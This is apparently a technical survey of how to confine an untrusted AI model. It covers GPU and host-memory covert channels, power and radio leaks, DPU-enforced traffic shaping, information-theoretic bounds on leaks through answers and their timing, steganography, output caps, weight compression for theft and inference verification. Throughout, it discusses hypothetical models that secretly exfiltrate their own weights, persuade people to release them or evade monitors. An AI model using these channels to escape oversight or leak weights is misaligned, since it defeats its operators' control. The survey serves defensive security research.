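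The table compares these results with a channel between separate GPUs, described below.

| Position of sender and receiver | Hardware | Published rate | Time for a terabyte | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same compute unit (MPS) | H100 | 44 Mbit/s | 2 days | *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* |
| Separate MIG instances | Ampere generation | 31 kbit/s | 8 years | Zhang and colleagues |
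| Separate MIG instances | GH200 | 8.5 kbit/s | 30 years | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
| Separate MIG instances | H100 | 1.57 kbit/s | 160 years | Gu and colleagues |
| Separate GPUs in one server | Nvidia GPUs | 20 bit/s | 12,700 years | Song and colleagues |

On the H100, the published rate with MIG is 1.57 kilobits per second, about 28,000 times lower than with MPS. That is a large gain for protecting weights, but a 256-bit key would still leak in under a fifth of a second. This rate is also for only one known channel. *Veiled Pathways* found others that bypass MIG, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues mention an attack called MIGraine that works even when each instance is a separate virtual GPU.

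Nvidia told the PAGE404 researchers that it doesn't consider their findings a security issue. It said the leakage is coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers replied that their attacks don't require a shared NVLink. "Coarse" may fairly describe what a spy learns about an unwitting neighbour, but it is a poor reason to dismiss a covert channel of 8,500 bits per second. An operator who needs to confine a model can't rely on MIG to block such channels.

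The known defences are also less useful against a model that leaks deliberately. Gu and colleagues suggest that a victim could hide its activity by running fewer, longer GPU programs or adding barriers at random, but a cooperating sender would do neither. Monitoring is also difficult because existing detectors rely on performance counters that MIG keeps separate for each instance, so a detector in one instance would probably miss an attacker in another. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest monitoring all the instances from the host instead.

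### Separate GPUs with shared memory

MIG matters less for the largest models because they don't fit in one instance. According to *C2CServe* (2026), a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 GB just to store them at two bytes each, while a whole GH200 GPU has 96 GB. An operator could therefore give each model one or more whole GPUs.

Separate GPUs still have a covert channel between them if they share main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) sent 20 bits per second between GPUs in one server with almost no errors, a rate that would leak a 256-bit key in about 13 seconds. The GPUs had no direct link, and the receiver only timed its own reads from main memory.

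The likely cause is the IOMMU, which translates the addresses a device uses by looking them up in tables in main memory. When a GPU uses many different pages, its IOMMU does more lookups, and these compete with the other GPU's reads. When Song and colleagues turned off the IOMMU's address translation, the signal disappeared, and when they turned it back on, the signal returned. They didn't observe the lookups directly, so this explanation is an inference.

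A proof that includes the IOMMU might relax seL4's assumption that no device accesses memory directly, by showing that a GPU can't read or overwrite another domain's memory. But the IOMMU lookups that enforce this rule can themselves create a timing channel.

Song and colleagues used contention for memory to learn about a language model on another GPU, although Ge and colleagues had thought that side channels through the memory bus were probably infeasible. Their estimates of the model's answer lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, and they could often tell whether it had refused a request. The method needs steady traffic between the GPU and main memory, and it failed against a production system that sent data in bursts. This limitation matters less for confinement, because a cooperating sender can choose its own traffic.

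Moving the GPUs to separate memory controllers, the circuits that manage access to memory, nearly removed the signal. With a shared controller, the sender's activity delayed the receiver's reads by hundreds of nanoseconds, but with separate controllers the change was less than one nanosecond. An operator can often give the GPUs separate controllers in a server with two main processors. Doing so is a good defence against this channel, but it doesn't rule out channels through other parts that the GPUs still share.

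### Power, heat and radio

Computation has physical effects that can carry a signal. A program that works the processor hard draws more power and heats the chip. The processor may then lower its clock frequency, which slows other programs on it. Some chips also turn off idle circuits to save power, so the next program to need them may have to wait. *Veiled Pathways* demonstrated a similar covert channel, in which programs that share a GPU using MPS communicate through changes in its memory frequency.

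If a chip's temperature affects its speed, temperature is part of the hidden state that time protection has to divide or reset, but the kernel can't instantly cool the chip when it switches domains. An operator could fix the clock at a speed low enough that heat never changes it. An instrument outside the machine could still measure its heat, power use and radio waves, which a theorem about registers, memory and a clock doesn't cover.

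A modified chip can also leak weights by radio. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hidden circuit that adds one byte of the weights to each Wi-Fi frame, the basic unit of a Wi-Fi transmission. An eavesdropper needs to be within normal Wi-Fi range, roughly 30 to 50 metres indoors. On a fast, stable connection, the largest of the four small models tested would leak within two hours, but a terabyte of weights would take a trillion frames.

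The hidden circuit added only about 1% to the logic used in the test device, and a kernel proof would not reveal it. But a model can't modify its own chip, so this attack needs help from whoever designs or makes the hardware. It also needs a Wi-Fi transmitter, which an operator can leave out of a server.

Physical effects can break memory protection. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same row of memory cells so often that bits change in nearby rows. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite two attacks on GPUs, GPUBreach and GeForge, that use such changes to corrupt the tables controlling access to memory and gain extra privileges. Another, GPUThor, works despite error-correcting memory. On vulnerable hardware, such an attack could undermine the proof's guarantee about storage channels as well as any guarantee about timing.

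### Enforcement on a separate device

For confinement, time protection requires running only one domain at a time, which could leave much of a large machine idle. IOValve instead gives untrusted software whole machines and controls what leaves them. The controls run on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system.

IOValve is designed for someone who processes confidential data on rented machines in a public cloud. The data owner trusts neither the software that processes the data nor any of the cloud provider's software, including the software in its network equipment. Lee and colleagues assume that the two may collude to leak the data, so the design is a good fit for an untrusted model with an outside partner. The owner trusts the hardware, its physical security and the code on the DPU. IOValve doesn't protect against physical attacks,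 or against software that gives wrong results or stops working.

The DPU is the machine's only connection to the network. The owner installs code on it, checks remotely that the right code is running, and uses it to install the software on the main machine. Data then leaves in five steps:

1. The untrusted software puts a message in a buffer in the main machine's memory.
2. The DPU regularly checks the buffer and copies any message into its own memory, which the main machine can't access.
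3. It pads the message to a fixed size, or creates a dummy message if there is nothing to send.
4. It encrypts the message and sends it at a fixed interval to a destination that the owner approved in advance.
5. The DPU at the other end throws away the dummies and delivers the real messages.

An observer on the network sees encrypted packets of the same size at regular intervals, whatever the model does. This is Lampson's masking, with dummy packets instead of pointless disk traffic. The DPUs also open all their connections at the start and keep them open, so the model can't signal by opening or closing one.

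Without the separate memory, the model could delay the packets. When an ordinary network card sent data from the main machine's memory, heavy memory use raised the average round trip from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds. With the data in the DPU's memory, the average rose only from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds. Heavy traffic on the connection to the DPU added 20% to the round trip in the ordinary design and 0.85% in IOValve.

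Lee and colleagues conclude that IOValve is robust against these channels, but their measurements don't show that the effect is zero. Their statistic compares two sets of timings, with 0 meaning identical and 1 meaning completely separate. For IOValve it was 0.069 with heavy memory use and 0.09 with heavy traffic to the DPU. With 1,000 independent measurements in each set, chance alone would produce a value above about 0.061 only 5% of the time. The small differences could come from drift between tests, and the fixed sending schedule, which the researchers had turned off, should hide much of any real effect. Still, a test of the complete system would be stronger evidence.

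The slowdown was small for work that involves a lot of computation:

| Task | Effect of IOValve |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | 2.1–4.1% longer |
| Answering prompts in batches (Llama 3 8B) | 0.2–8.5% fewer tokens per second; 1.4% fewer at the best batch size |
| Training and fine-tuning a molecular model | 3.4–5.1% longer |
| Sending data over the network | 16.8–39.1% lower throughput |

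These results come from two machines, each with one old GPU (an Nvidia P40). Faster GPUs would spend less time computing between messages, so the network slowdown could matter more in a modern cluster.

IOValve has no machine-checked proof. Its DPU code is about 2,000 lines of C, but the DPU in the tests also ran Linux, so the owner has to trust far more code. The main machine has few ways to attack the code on the DPU, because the DPU only copies fixed-size messages from fixed locations. A verified kernel could replace Linux there, but the current seL4 proofs would not cover the DPU's 16 cores or its direct memory access.

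### A whole machine for each model

Giving a model its own machine removes most on-chip covert channels, because a signal sent through a cache or a memory controller can reach only a receiver that uses the same hardware. Proctor and Neumann argued for separate processors in 1992 for much the same reason. Separation is also a more convincing defence than patching each new channel, because it covers shared parts of a chip that nobody has examined yet.

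However, the separation has to be complete. Monitoring software on the model's machine could act as a receiver if it can send its results elsewhere. Most servers also contain a small management computer that can restart the machine and often has its own network connection. In IOValve, the DPU controls this computer. The operator must also keep other secrets off the model's machine, because a Spectre attack could still reach them there.

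For a model that needs dozens of GPUs, the boundary has to enclose a whole cluster, including the links between its machines. IOValve does this by putting a DPU in every machine and making the traffic between them regular. The operator already uses whole machines for such a model, so dedicating them may cost little extra. Dedicating machines to the code that agents run costs much more, because a small program rarely needs a whole server. Isolating 1,200 agents this way, about as many as in OpenAI's July 2026 episode, would take 1,200 machines.

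Even then, the agents might not be fully separate. Services with many users commonly process several requests together on the same GPUs, so two agents could run code on separate machines and still share the hardware that runs the model. One agent's requests might then affect how quickly the other gets its answers. To rule this out, the operator would have to give each agent its own copy of the model or keep other requests from affecting response times.

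The routes out of a dedicated machine or cluster are its network connection and its physical emissions. Shielding and distance can weaken the emissions. IOValve's fixed schedule works well for training, where messages between machines are large and regular. Lee and colleagues consider it less suitable for chatbots, because prompt and answer lengths are hard to predict and padding them all to a safe size would waste much of the network's capacity.

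## Leakage through permitted outputs and their timing

A model on its own machine still needs a network connection to deliver its answers, and noninterference doesn't limit what those answers contain. The seL4 theorem compares two runs. Suppose the model answers "yes" in the run where its secret is 1 and "no" in the run where it is 0. If the policy allows the model to answer the receiver, the theorem guarantees nothing about what the receiver sees in these two runs. Under the later definition for time protection, this permission no longer covers signals through the cache, but it still covers the text of the message.

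A useful answer has to depend on what the model knows. A rule about which domain may send to which can't separate the dependence the user wanted from the dependence that carries a secret, so a better proof that the system enforces the rule wouldn't prevent the leak. In Lampson's confinement problem, the bill a service sends could leak information in the same way, even in a strict format.

### Counting the possible answers

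Suppose every response must be one of $N$ messages and must arrive in one of $T$ time slots. The receiver can then see at most $N \times T$ different outcomes. If $X$ is the secret and $Y$ is what the receiver sees, then

$$I(X;Y) \le H(Y) \le \log_2(N \times T),$$

because an observation can't reveal more than its own entropy, and the entropy is highest when all the outcomes are equally likely. The bound holds for any model and any encoding. It only requires a trusted gateway that rejects all other messages and holds each response until its slot.

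A yes-or-no answer at a fixed hour has $N = 2$ and $T = 1$, so it carries at most 1 bit. If the model could choose any of the 24 hours in a day, the limit would be $\log_2 48$, or about 5.6 bits, most of it from the timing.

A sandbox can also leak information through its failures. *Only Pay for What You Leak* (Torok and Levy, 2023) presents Sandcastle, a browser sandbox that limits leaks by counting possible outcomes. Web pages can identify users by combining details of their devices, so Sandcastle lets a page's code read such details only inside a sandbox. The developer must declare in advance which values the sandbox may return and when. In one example, the values are true and false and the times are 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds, which makes six outcomes, or about 2.6 bits. Sandcastle deducts these bits from a budget. But the code can also run out of time or return an invalid value. If the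 page can see these errors, even a sandbox with one permitted value and one permitted time has three possible outcomes and can leak $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. A gateway for a yes-or-no model could avoid this by sending "no" whenever it has no valid answer.

The bound is much larger for longer answers. Suppose a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of $2^{17}$, or about 131,000. There are $2^{17{,}000}$ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, so one answer can carry up to 17,000 bits even if it arrives at a fixed time. That is enough for 66 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

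This bound is loose for ordinary text, because almost all of those sequences are gibberish that a reader or a simple filter would notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that hides up to 5 bits per word in readable text. At that rate a 500-word page carries 2,500 bits, or nearly ten keys, and a better method could carry more.

How much information text can hide without looking unusual depends on how much ordinary answers vary. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that the best methods for hiding messages in language model output use nearly all of this variation. They also cite a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, which shows that if basic cryptography is possible, then for any efficient filter there is a way to hide messages that the filter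 flags hardly more often than innocent text. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the method is fast enough to use, but it is a strong reason not to rely on a filter that only reads the answers.

### Releasing answers on a schedule

A gateway can reduce $T$ by releasing answers only at set times. *Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds* (Aviram, Hu and colleagues, 2010) suggests returning results once per millisecond, second or minute. For a job that may take up to an hour, these schedules allow about 22, 12 and 6 bits per job. The gain is modest because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of slots.

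To remove the leak completely, the gateway has to make every job appear to take as long as the slowest one. Wei, Harris and colleagues report in *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels* that this is reasonable for encryption code, whose running time varies little, but causes very large overhead for general programs. For a steady stream of messages, the gateway can fill empty slots with dummy messages, as IOValve does.

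Predictive mitigation is a compromise in which the gateway predicts when outputs will be ready and releases them on that schedule. The timing leaks nothing as long as the program keeps up. If the program misses a slot, the miss leaks some information, and the gateway responds by doubling the interval between slots.

The doubling keeps the total leak small. Let $t$ be the running time, measured in units of the first interval. The intervals grow as 1, 2, 4 and so on, so $n$ misses take at least $2^n - 1$ units, and there can be at most $\log_2(t+1)$ of them. Each miss falls at one of at most $t$ moments or doesn't happen at all. Counting the possible patterns gives

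$$\text{bits leaked through timing} \le \left(\log_2(t+1)\right)^2.$$

If the first interval is one second, the limit is about 269 bits after a day and 620 after a year. A model that could freely choose whether to send a message each second could signal 86,400 bits in a day. Missing slots would also slow the model's output. After 16 misses, it could send only one message every 18 hours.

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) showed that a general class of timing mitigation schemes can keep leakage within any chosen limit, but they slow programs down, including honest programs with irregular running times.

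A low limit on total leakage can still leave particular secrets exposed. Wei and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell which of 200 popular websites a victim had opened in Chrome, using only the loading time. With predictive mitigation, the attacker's first three guesses included the right site only 10.7% of the time on average, but for close to 9% of the sites they included it more than 90% of the time. Sites whose loading time fell near a point where the interval doubles could become easier to identify than with no defence. Identifying one site in 200 takes less than 8 bits, so even a strict limit on leaked bits can't rule this out.

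### Taking away the clock

According to Aviram and colleagues, a program needs two clocks to read a timing channel. The first is a process that another program can speed up or slow down, such as the program's own memory accesses. The second is a steady reference to compare it with. Time protection aims to keep other programs from affecting the first clock, while deterministic execution removes the second.

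A program with two threads can keep time even when the processor's clock is hidden, by counting in a loop on one thread and reading the count from the other. Determinator, an experimental operating system by Aviram and colleagues, therefore gives each process a single thread and memory that no other process can write to while it runs. Processes exchange data only at points fixed by their own code. A process can wait for a particular child process to stop, but it can't check which of several children stopped first. As a result, a job's output depends only on its explicit inputs, however the system schedules the work.

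This would let programs that don't trust each other run at the same time on different cores, which time protection can't allow when a sender is trying to leak, but all of the programs would have to be deterministic. Determinator also needed software written for it, and the 2010 version had no permanent storage.

*Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) extended the idea to ordinary operating systems such as Linux. Deterland is a hypervisor, a program that runs virtual machines. It replaces the clock inside each virtual machine with an artificial one that advances with the number of instructions executed. Network messages and other input and output enter or leave the virtual machine only at the end of a fixed interval. Software inside can still learn the time from an outside message, but only once per interval, so the network messages that served as a clock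 in the Cloudflare attack would make a much coarser clock here.

Deterland's overhead was below 10% in some configurations for programs that mostly compute or can tolerate delays, but higher for interactive work. Part of the overhead arises because x86 processors can't count instructions exactly, so Deterland has to do some of the counting in software. The intervals might hardly slow an agent that compiles code for an hour, but an agent that makes many short requests to a website would have to wait for an interval to end each time.

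Removing the model's clock stops it from receiving signals but not from sending them, because a sender only has to make something take longer and the receiver does the timing. The online essay *Side-channels* explains that a program that can only compute a deterministic function learns nothing beyond its explicit inputs, while an outside observer can use an accurate clock, a sensitive microphone or a measurement of magnetic fields. Determinism can therefore protect another program's encryption key from the model. It can also stop other programs on the machine from reading the model's signals if they have no clocks either. But a receiver on the internet still has a clock and can see when each job finishes.

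Readers of the essay doubted that anyone could make a computer perfectly deterministic. One cited hardware faults, such as memory errors caused by cosmic rays. The essay's author replied that supercomputers have between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours and that training GPT-3 took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours, so a training run would have at most 0.06 expected faults. Another reader raised Rowhammer, where the number of memory accesses needed to change a bit might depend on how fast they come, which would give the program a crude timer. A low rate of random faults doesn't protect against this, because a Rowhammer program causes faults deliberately.

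Graphics processors (GPUs) pose a more practical difficulty. Rinberg and colleagues explain that a language model can produce different tokens from the same prompt and the same random seed, the number that determines its random choices. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total. On a GPU, that order often depends on how many requests the chip is handling at once, so other users' activity can affect a model's output. The essay suggests that a lab could enforce determinism on GPUs with no noticeable slowdown, but it gives no measurements.

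### A hard cap on outgoing traffic

An operator can limit how much a model sends instead of controlling what it sends. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes this the last line of defence for model weights. Security Level 5 (SL5) is protection that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. The preliminary draft keeps the weights in enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network with no outside connections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so that extracting the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media.

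The cap is a form of the counting bound. If at most $B$ bits can leave, there are at most $2^B$ possible messages, and better encoding can't increase that number. The timing of the traffic needs its own limit, such as a fixed schedule. The draft leaves organisations to choose the cap according to the size of the model and the threat.

Thiergart and colleagues say the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest keeping the outputs small, for example by removing the model's reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or by sending out only high-level plans for experiments and having less capable models carry them out.

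A busy public service might not satisfy that assumption. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a one-terabyte model whose service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, as much data as the weights themselves. The approach better suits the draft's main use case, a lab that uses its best model internally to automate AI research.

The draft also classes models that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat. It says defences against foreign states will probably cover much of this threat, but it doesn't yet include any measures specific to misaligned AI.

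### How small the stolen weights can be

A thief doesn't need an exact copy of the weights. Developers compress models up to about fourfold to run them more cheaply, but their compressed models have to work immediately and run fast. Brown and colleagues dropped both requirements, which let them compress models much further and then repair the damage with brief extra training. A thief could do this training after the theft.

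Brown and colleagues got their best result with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight and then retrained, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. The retraining used 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in the original training. Random weights with the same retraining scored 25.6%, about what guessing would give, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

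The results for the larger Qwen2-7B are less alarming. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, and to 65.5% at about 3 bits. Its retraining used only 50 million tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. The paper suggests that they are easier to compress, and that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. But that figure is based only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and nobody tested whether the model still worked.

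To estimate how compression affects the theft of model weights, Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker who has already taken over the servers of a public AI service and hides the weights in answers to accounts the attacker controls. The model has 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each. The table uses their highest values for the number of accounts (200,000) and the share of the output that is hidden data (a tenth). It also uses their assumptions of 32-fold compression and a 0.1% chance of detection each day.

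| Daily output per account | Time, full weights | Time, compressed | Chance of no detection, full weights | Chance of no detection, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months | 0.2% | 83% |
| 10 pages of text and one image | 4 months | 4 days | 89% | 99.6% |

The paper's claim that compression cuts the time from months to days therefore fits a service that also produces images. With text alone, the time falls from years to months. These estimates are rough because, in the paper's model, the chance of detection doesn't rise when the attacker sends more. The model also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the servers, which the operator might notice. The experiments don't support 32-fold compression without a clear loss of quality. At a similar level (0.58 bits per weight), Qwen2-1.5B scored 48.4%.

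Compression makes an output cap less protective, but not useless. If an operator chose a limit at which the uncompressed weights would take ten years to leave, 16-fold compression would reduce that to about seven and a half months. The operator should therefore set the limit for the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing. Nobody knows how small that is for a frontier model. Training models to resist compression doesn't yet help much, since it raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10%.

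### Checking answers by recomputing them

Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to reduce how much each answer can hide. They assume that an attacker controls the server that runs the model and can alter its answers. The check has four steps:

1. A separate gateway records each prompt and answer, along with the random seed.
2. An isolated server picks a random sample of these records, which the attacker can't predict.
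3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each prompt and answer to work out which token the model should have chosen at each position.
4. It flags tokens that an honest server would have been unlikely to produce.

The third step takes less time than writing the answer did, because the checker already has the whole text and can process all positions in parallel.

If GPUs were fully deterministic, each position would have exactly one correct token, and an attacker who changed any token would risk detection. Because of rounding, the checker sometimes has to accept more than one. If it accepts the set $A_i$ at position $i$, an answer made only of accepted tokens can carry at most

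$$\sum_i \log_2 |A_i| \ \text{bits},$$

where $|A_i|$ is the number of tokens in the set. This is the counting bound again, with far fewer messages to count. In the experiments only about 2% of positions were open to more than one token. If each of those had two choices, a 1,000-token answer could hide about 20 bits, compared with 17,000 without the check. Rinberg and colleagues use this as a simplified picture and warn that an attacker might find prompts that leave more positions open.

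The measured bound is less strict, partly because it also counts what the attacker could send in tokens that the checker flags. The researchers tested four open models with 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information that could leak to below 0.5%. In their example of a one-terabyte model, leaking the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about a day. With the 16-fold compression that Brown and colleagues report, it would take about two weeks.

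The paper reports a false-alarm rate below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its introduction. On a service with millions of users, a security team might be able to investigate the alarms at the lower rate but not at the higher one. The check also detects suspicious answers without stopping them, unless the operator holds each answer until it passes.

Two of the paper's other assumptions matter more for an untrusted model. One is that the attacker can't use timing or any other side channel, so the check also needs a fixed release schedule or something similar. The other is that the model itself is not the source of the leak. If a model has read a secret and its weights lead it to hide that secret in its answer, the trusted copy will choose the same tokens and the check will pass. The method is therefore useful against a model that has taken over the software that serves it, but not against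 one that leaks through its normal choice of words.

### Weights, keys and single facts

The table compares how well the measures protect secrets of different sizes that the sender already holds.

| Measure | Large model's weights | 256-bit key | Yes-or-no fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers at fixed times | protected | can leak in 256 answers | can leak in one answer |
| Predictive mitigation (timing only) | protected | bound exceeds the key after about a day | not protected |
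| Cap on outgoing traffic | protected if the cap allows for compression | not protected by a cap sized for weights | not protected |
| Inference verification (compromised server only) | leak at least 200 times slower | can leak in a few answers | not protected |

The entry for keys under inference verification is based on 85 bits per 1,000-token answer, which is 0.5% of the 17,000-bit limit. Keys are random, so compression doesn't shorten them.

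A limit on the number of bits also doesn't control which bits leave. Torok and Levy describe a sandbox that reads two 8-bit secrets and then returns 8 bits. Those bits could be all of one secret, all of the other or half of each, and there is no way to tell from outside, so neither secret can be assumed safe. Likewise, an operator who lets a model send 1,000 bits can't assume that any key or password the model has read is still secret. A small secret is safe only if the model's answers can't depend on it, which is another reason to keep keys out of the model's domain.

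## Whether the model's capability weakens the guarantee

The seL4 confidentiality theorem holds for every program that could run in the model's domain, including any that a more capable model could write. Greater capability therefore doesn't help a model leak information on the machine that the theorem describes. It also doesn't help a model exceed an output limit calculated by counting the possible messages.

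Capability matters because real hardware differs from the machine described in the theorem. Real hardware has caches, predictors and sometimes undocumented registers, and a more capable model is more likely to find one that leaks. It can also hide more information in permitted outputs that still look like ordinary text, but never more than the counted limit.

Proved or counted limits therefore still hold as models improve, but limits that were only measured may not. Ge and colleagues' estimate of 0.3 bits per second through the protected kernel came from a simple, human-designed encoding. It is weak evidence of what a model could achieve after weeks of experiments on the same processor.

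Call any difference between the real machine and the proof's model a gap if it could carry a secret out. Then

$$P(\text{leak}) = P(\text{gap}) \times P(\text{found} \mid \text{gap}).$$

A sandbox full of flaws may still hold against a weak attacker, because the attacker is unlikely to find and exploit one. As models improve, the chance that they will do so approaches 1, and the operator has to rely on the sandbox having no exploitable flaws. For a sandbox that depends on Linux, which probably has tens of thousands of bugs, the chance that such a flaw exists is also close to 1. The seL4 proof reduces that chance to zero for storage channels, as long as its assumptions hold, but doesn't change it for timing channels. Operators therefore have more reason to want the proof as models become more capable, but also more reason to doubt its assumptions.

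### The undecidability argument

Some researchers have argued that mathematics rules out containing a sufficiently capable AI at all. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, base this on the halting problem. Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program would harm people.
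2. Take any program $T$, and build a new program that first runs $T$ in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm exactly when $T$ stops.
4. The procedure could therefore tell whether any $T$ stops, which is impossible.

The proof is sound, but an isolating kernel never needs such a procedure, because it doesn't predict what the model's program will do. It denies the program access to other domains' memory whatever the program does, and the timer ends the program's turn whether or not the program would ever have stopped. The second step of the argument even relies on isolation, through the assumption that $T$ can't hurt anyone while it has no contact with the outside world.

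Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion about containment depends on an unusual definition. They call a machine containable if some strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. A sandbox that blocks every route out doesn't meet this definition, because it also blocks harmless actions. In the 2021 version, they assume a best case in which people have already contained the AI perfectly, and ask whether those people could then verify that it is harmless. The theorem is therefore about deciding when to let an AI out, and doesn't show that the sandbox leaks.

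Even for that decision, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs, which would not include a superintelligence. That would be a serious problem if someone had to verify the AI, but a verified sandbox only requires people to verify the kernel, which they have largely done.

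Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and decides whether to let it run. One of its rules resembles noninterference: the program's complete public output must be the same whether a secret bit is 0 or 1, ignoring timing. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can eventually confirm every program that obeys this rule, and that none can eventually confirm every program that breaks it. Outputs that match so far may still differ later, and a run that has published less than the other may have finished or may only be slow.

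A time limit makes the question decidable, but in the worst case a checker that is always right takes about as long as running the program for the whole limit. For the simpler rule that a program must never perform a forbidden action, such a checker also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. A kernel of ten thousand lines can confine a program of any size because it controls what the program can do and doesn't have to classify it. Pérez-Acle draws the same distinction between classifying programs and intercepting their actions.

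Undecidability does matter when an operator allows some output and wants to check in advance that a program won't put a secret in it. Pérez-Acle found that short tests were usually right on 2.2 million random programs. Only 1.6% of the programs ever performed the forbidden action, and a test of 128 steps caught all of those. But for any checker that doesn't use the whole time limit, there is a program that defeats it, and an untrusted model might write one. The operator can instead accept only programs that a checker can prove safe, as Linux does with small kernel extensions, though this means rejecting some harmless ones.

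### Whether a leakproof box is impossible or pointless

An older objection, from the philosopher David Chalmers, is more about usefulness than computation. He considered creating advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, and concluded that this was impossible or at least pointless. People have to observe an AI to get any use from it, and observing it lets information out. If the AI were far more intelligent than people and could communicate with them, it could probably persuade them to release it. Chalmers therefore thought that information about people would also have to be kept out of the simulated world, though even an imperfect one might be useful with early systems.

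In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) defined this task as the AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harm while people benefited from the AI.

The first part of the objection is correct, but it shows only that some information must get out, not that a particular secret must. A box that lets out only short answers is still quite useful for protecting a terabyte of weights.

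Persuasion is harder to dismiss, because a proof about a kernel doesn't cover the person who reads the answers. A cap on output limits the length of a message, but a short message may be enough to persuade. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, suggest restricting the most dangerous systems to a few yes-or-no questions and shuffling the answers, which would leave the AI almost no way to make an argument.

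Babcock and colleagues agree that containment isn't a long-term solution. They want to use it to test AI systems during development, and they divide the methods into three levels by cost. Light containment includes virtual machines, firewalls and ordinary sandboxes, which researchers will use if doing so is convenient. Medium containment adds modest costs, such as those of specialised hardware. Heavy containment requires strong theoretical reasons to believe that even a superintelligence couldn't get round it. Babcock and colleagues expect developers in a race to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind.

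The seL4 proof comes close to the heavy standard for storage channels. The slowdown from meeting the proof's assumptions may be acceptable for a domain that only runs a model's code, but running a large model itself under them would be far too slow for any developer who wanted to compete.

Babcock and colleagues also warn in their guidelines that an AI with strong technical skills might exploit the hardware, by finding surprising side channels or by varying a computer's power use to send a message. They found recent critical vulnerabilities in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they examined, so they recommend combining several dissimilar mechanisms with intrusion detection systems. This helps against software bugs, because a flaw in one layer may not exist in the next. It helps less against a covert channel in the processor, which can bypass every software layer on the same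 chip, so at least one layer would have to be separate hardware.

Babcock and colleagues also suggest hiding details of the containment from the AI, which is easier than hiding them from a human attacker because developers choose what the AI learns from. The seL4 theorem doesn't depend on this secrecy, since it assumes that attackers know the kernel's source code. Secrecy would be a weak defence against timing channels because much of the research on them is public and, as Babcock and colleagues acknowledge, an AI that can run experiments could use them to learn about its environment.

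*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for AI models that might study the hypervisor or its hardware to subvert it. The authors argue that engineers must design the software together with the processors, memory, network cards and storage to prevent leaks through side channels. They also want physical fail-safes like those in nuclear power plants.

### Containment Verification

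*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the all-programs argument higher up, to the agent framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool. The proof represents the model as a procedure that may return any action the framework accepts, so it doesn't depend on the model's training, aims or intelligence.

A policy in their system is a condition

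$$\Pi(s, a, e, s'),$$

where $s$ is the state before a step, $a$ is the action the model requests, $e$ is the resulting event and $s'$ is the state afterwards. If the framework refuses an action, $e$ is an event with no effect. The proof has two parts. One shows that an abstract specification obeys the policy at every step for every possible sequence of actions. The other shows that every step of a more detailed model of the framework matches a step of the specification in a way that preserves the policy. Together they imply that the detailed model also obeys the policy, whatever the AI requests.

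Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. They proved that the framework allows reads only inside a chosen folder and calls only to tools on an approved list, and that it stops after a set number of steps. A program called Dafny checks the proofs in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the agent's workflow and translates the verified code into Python.

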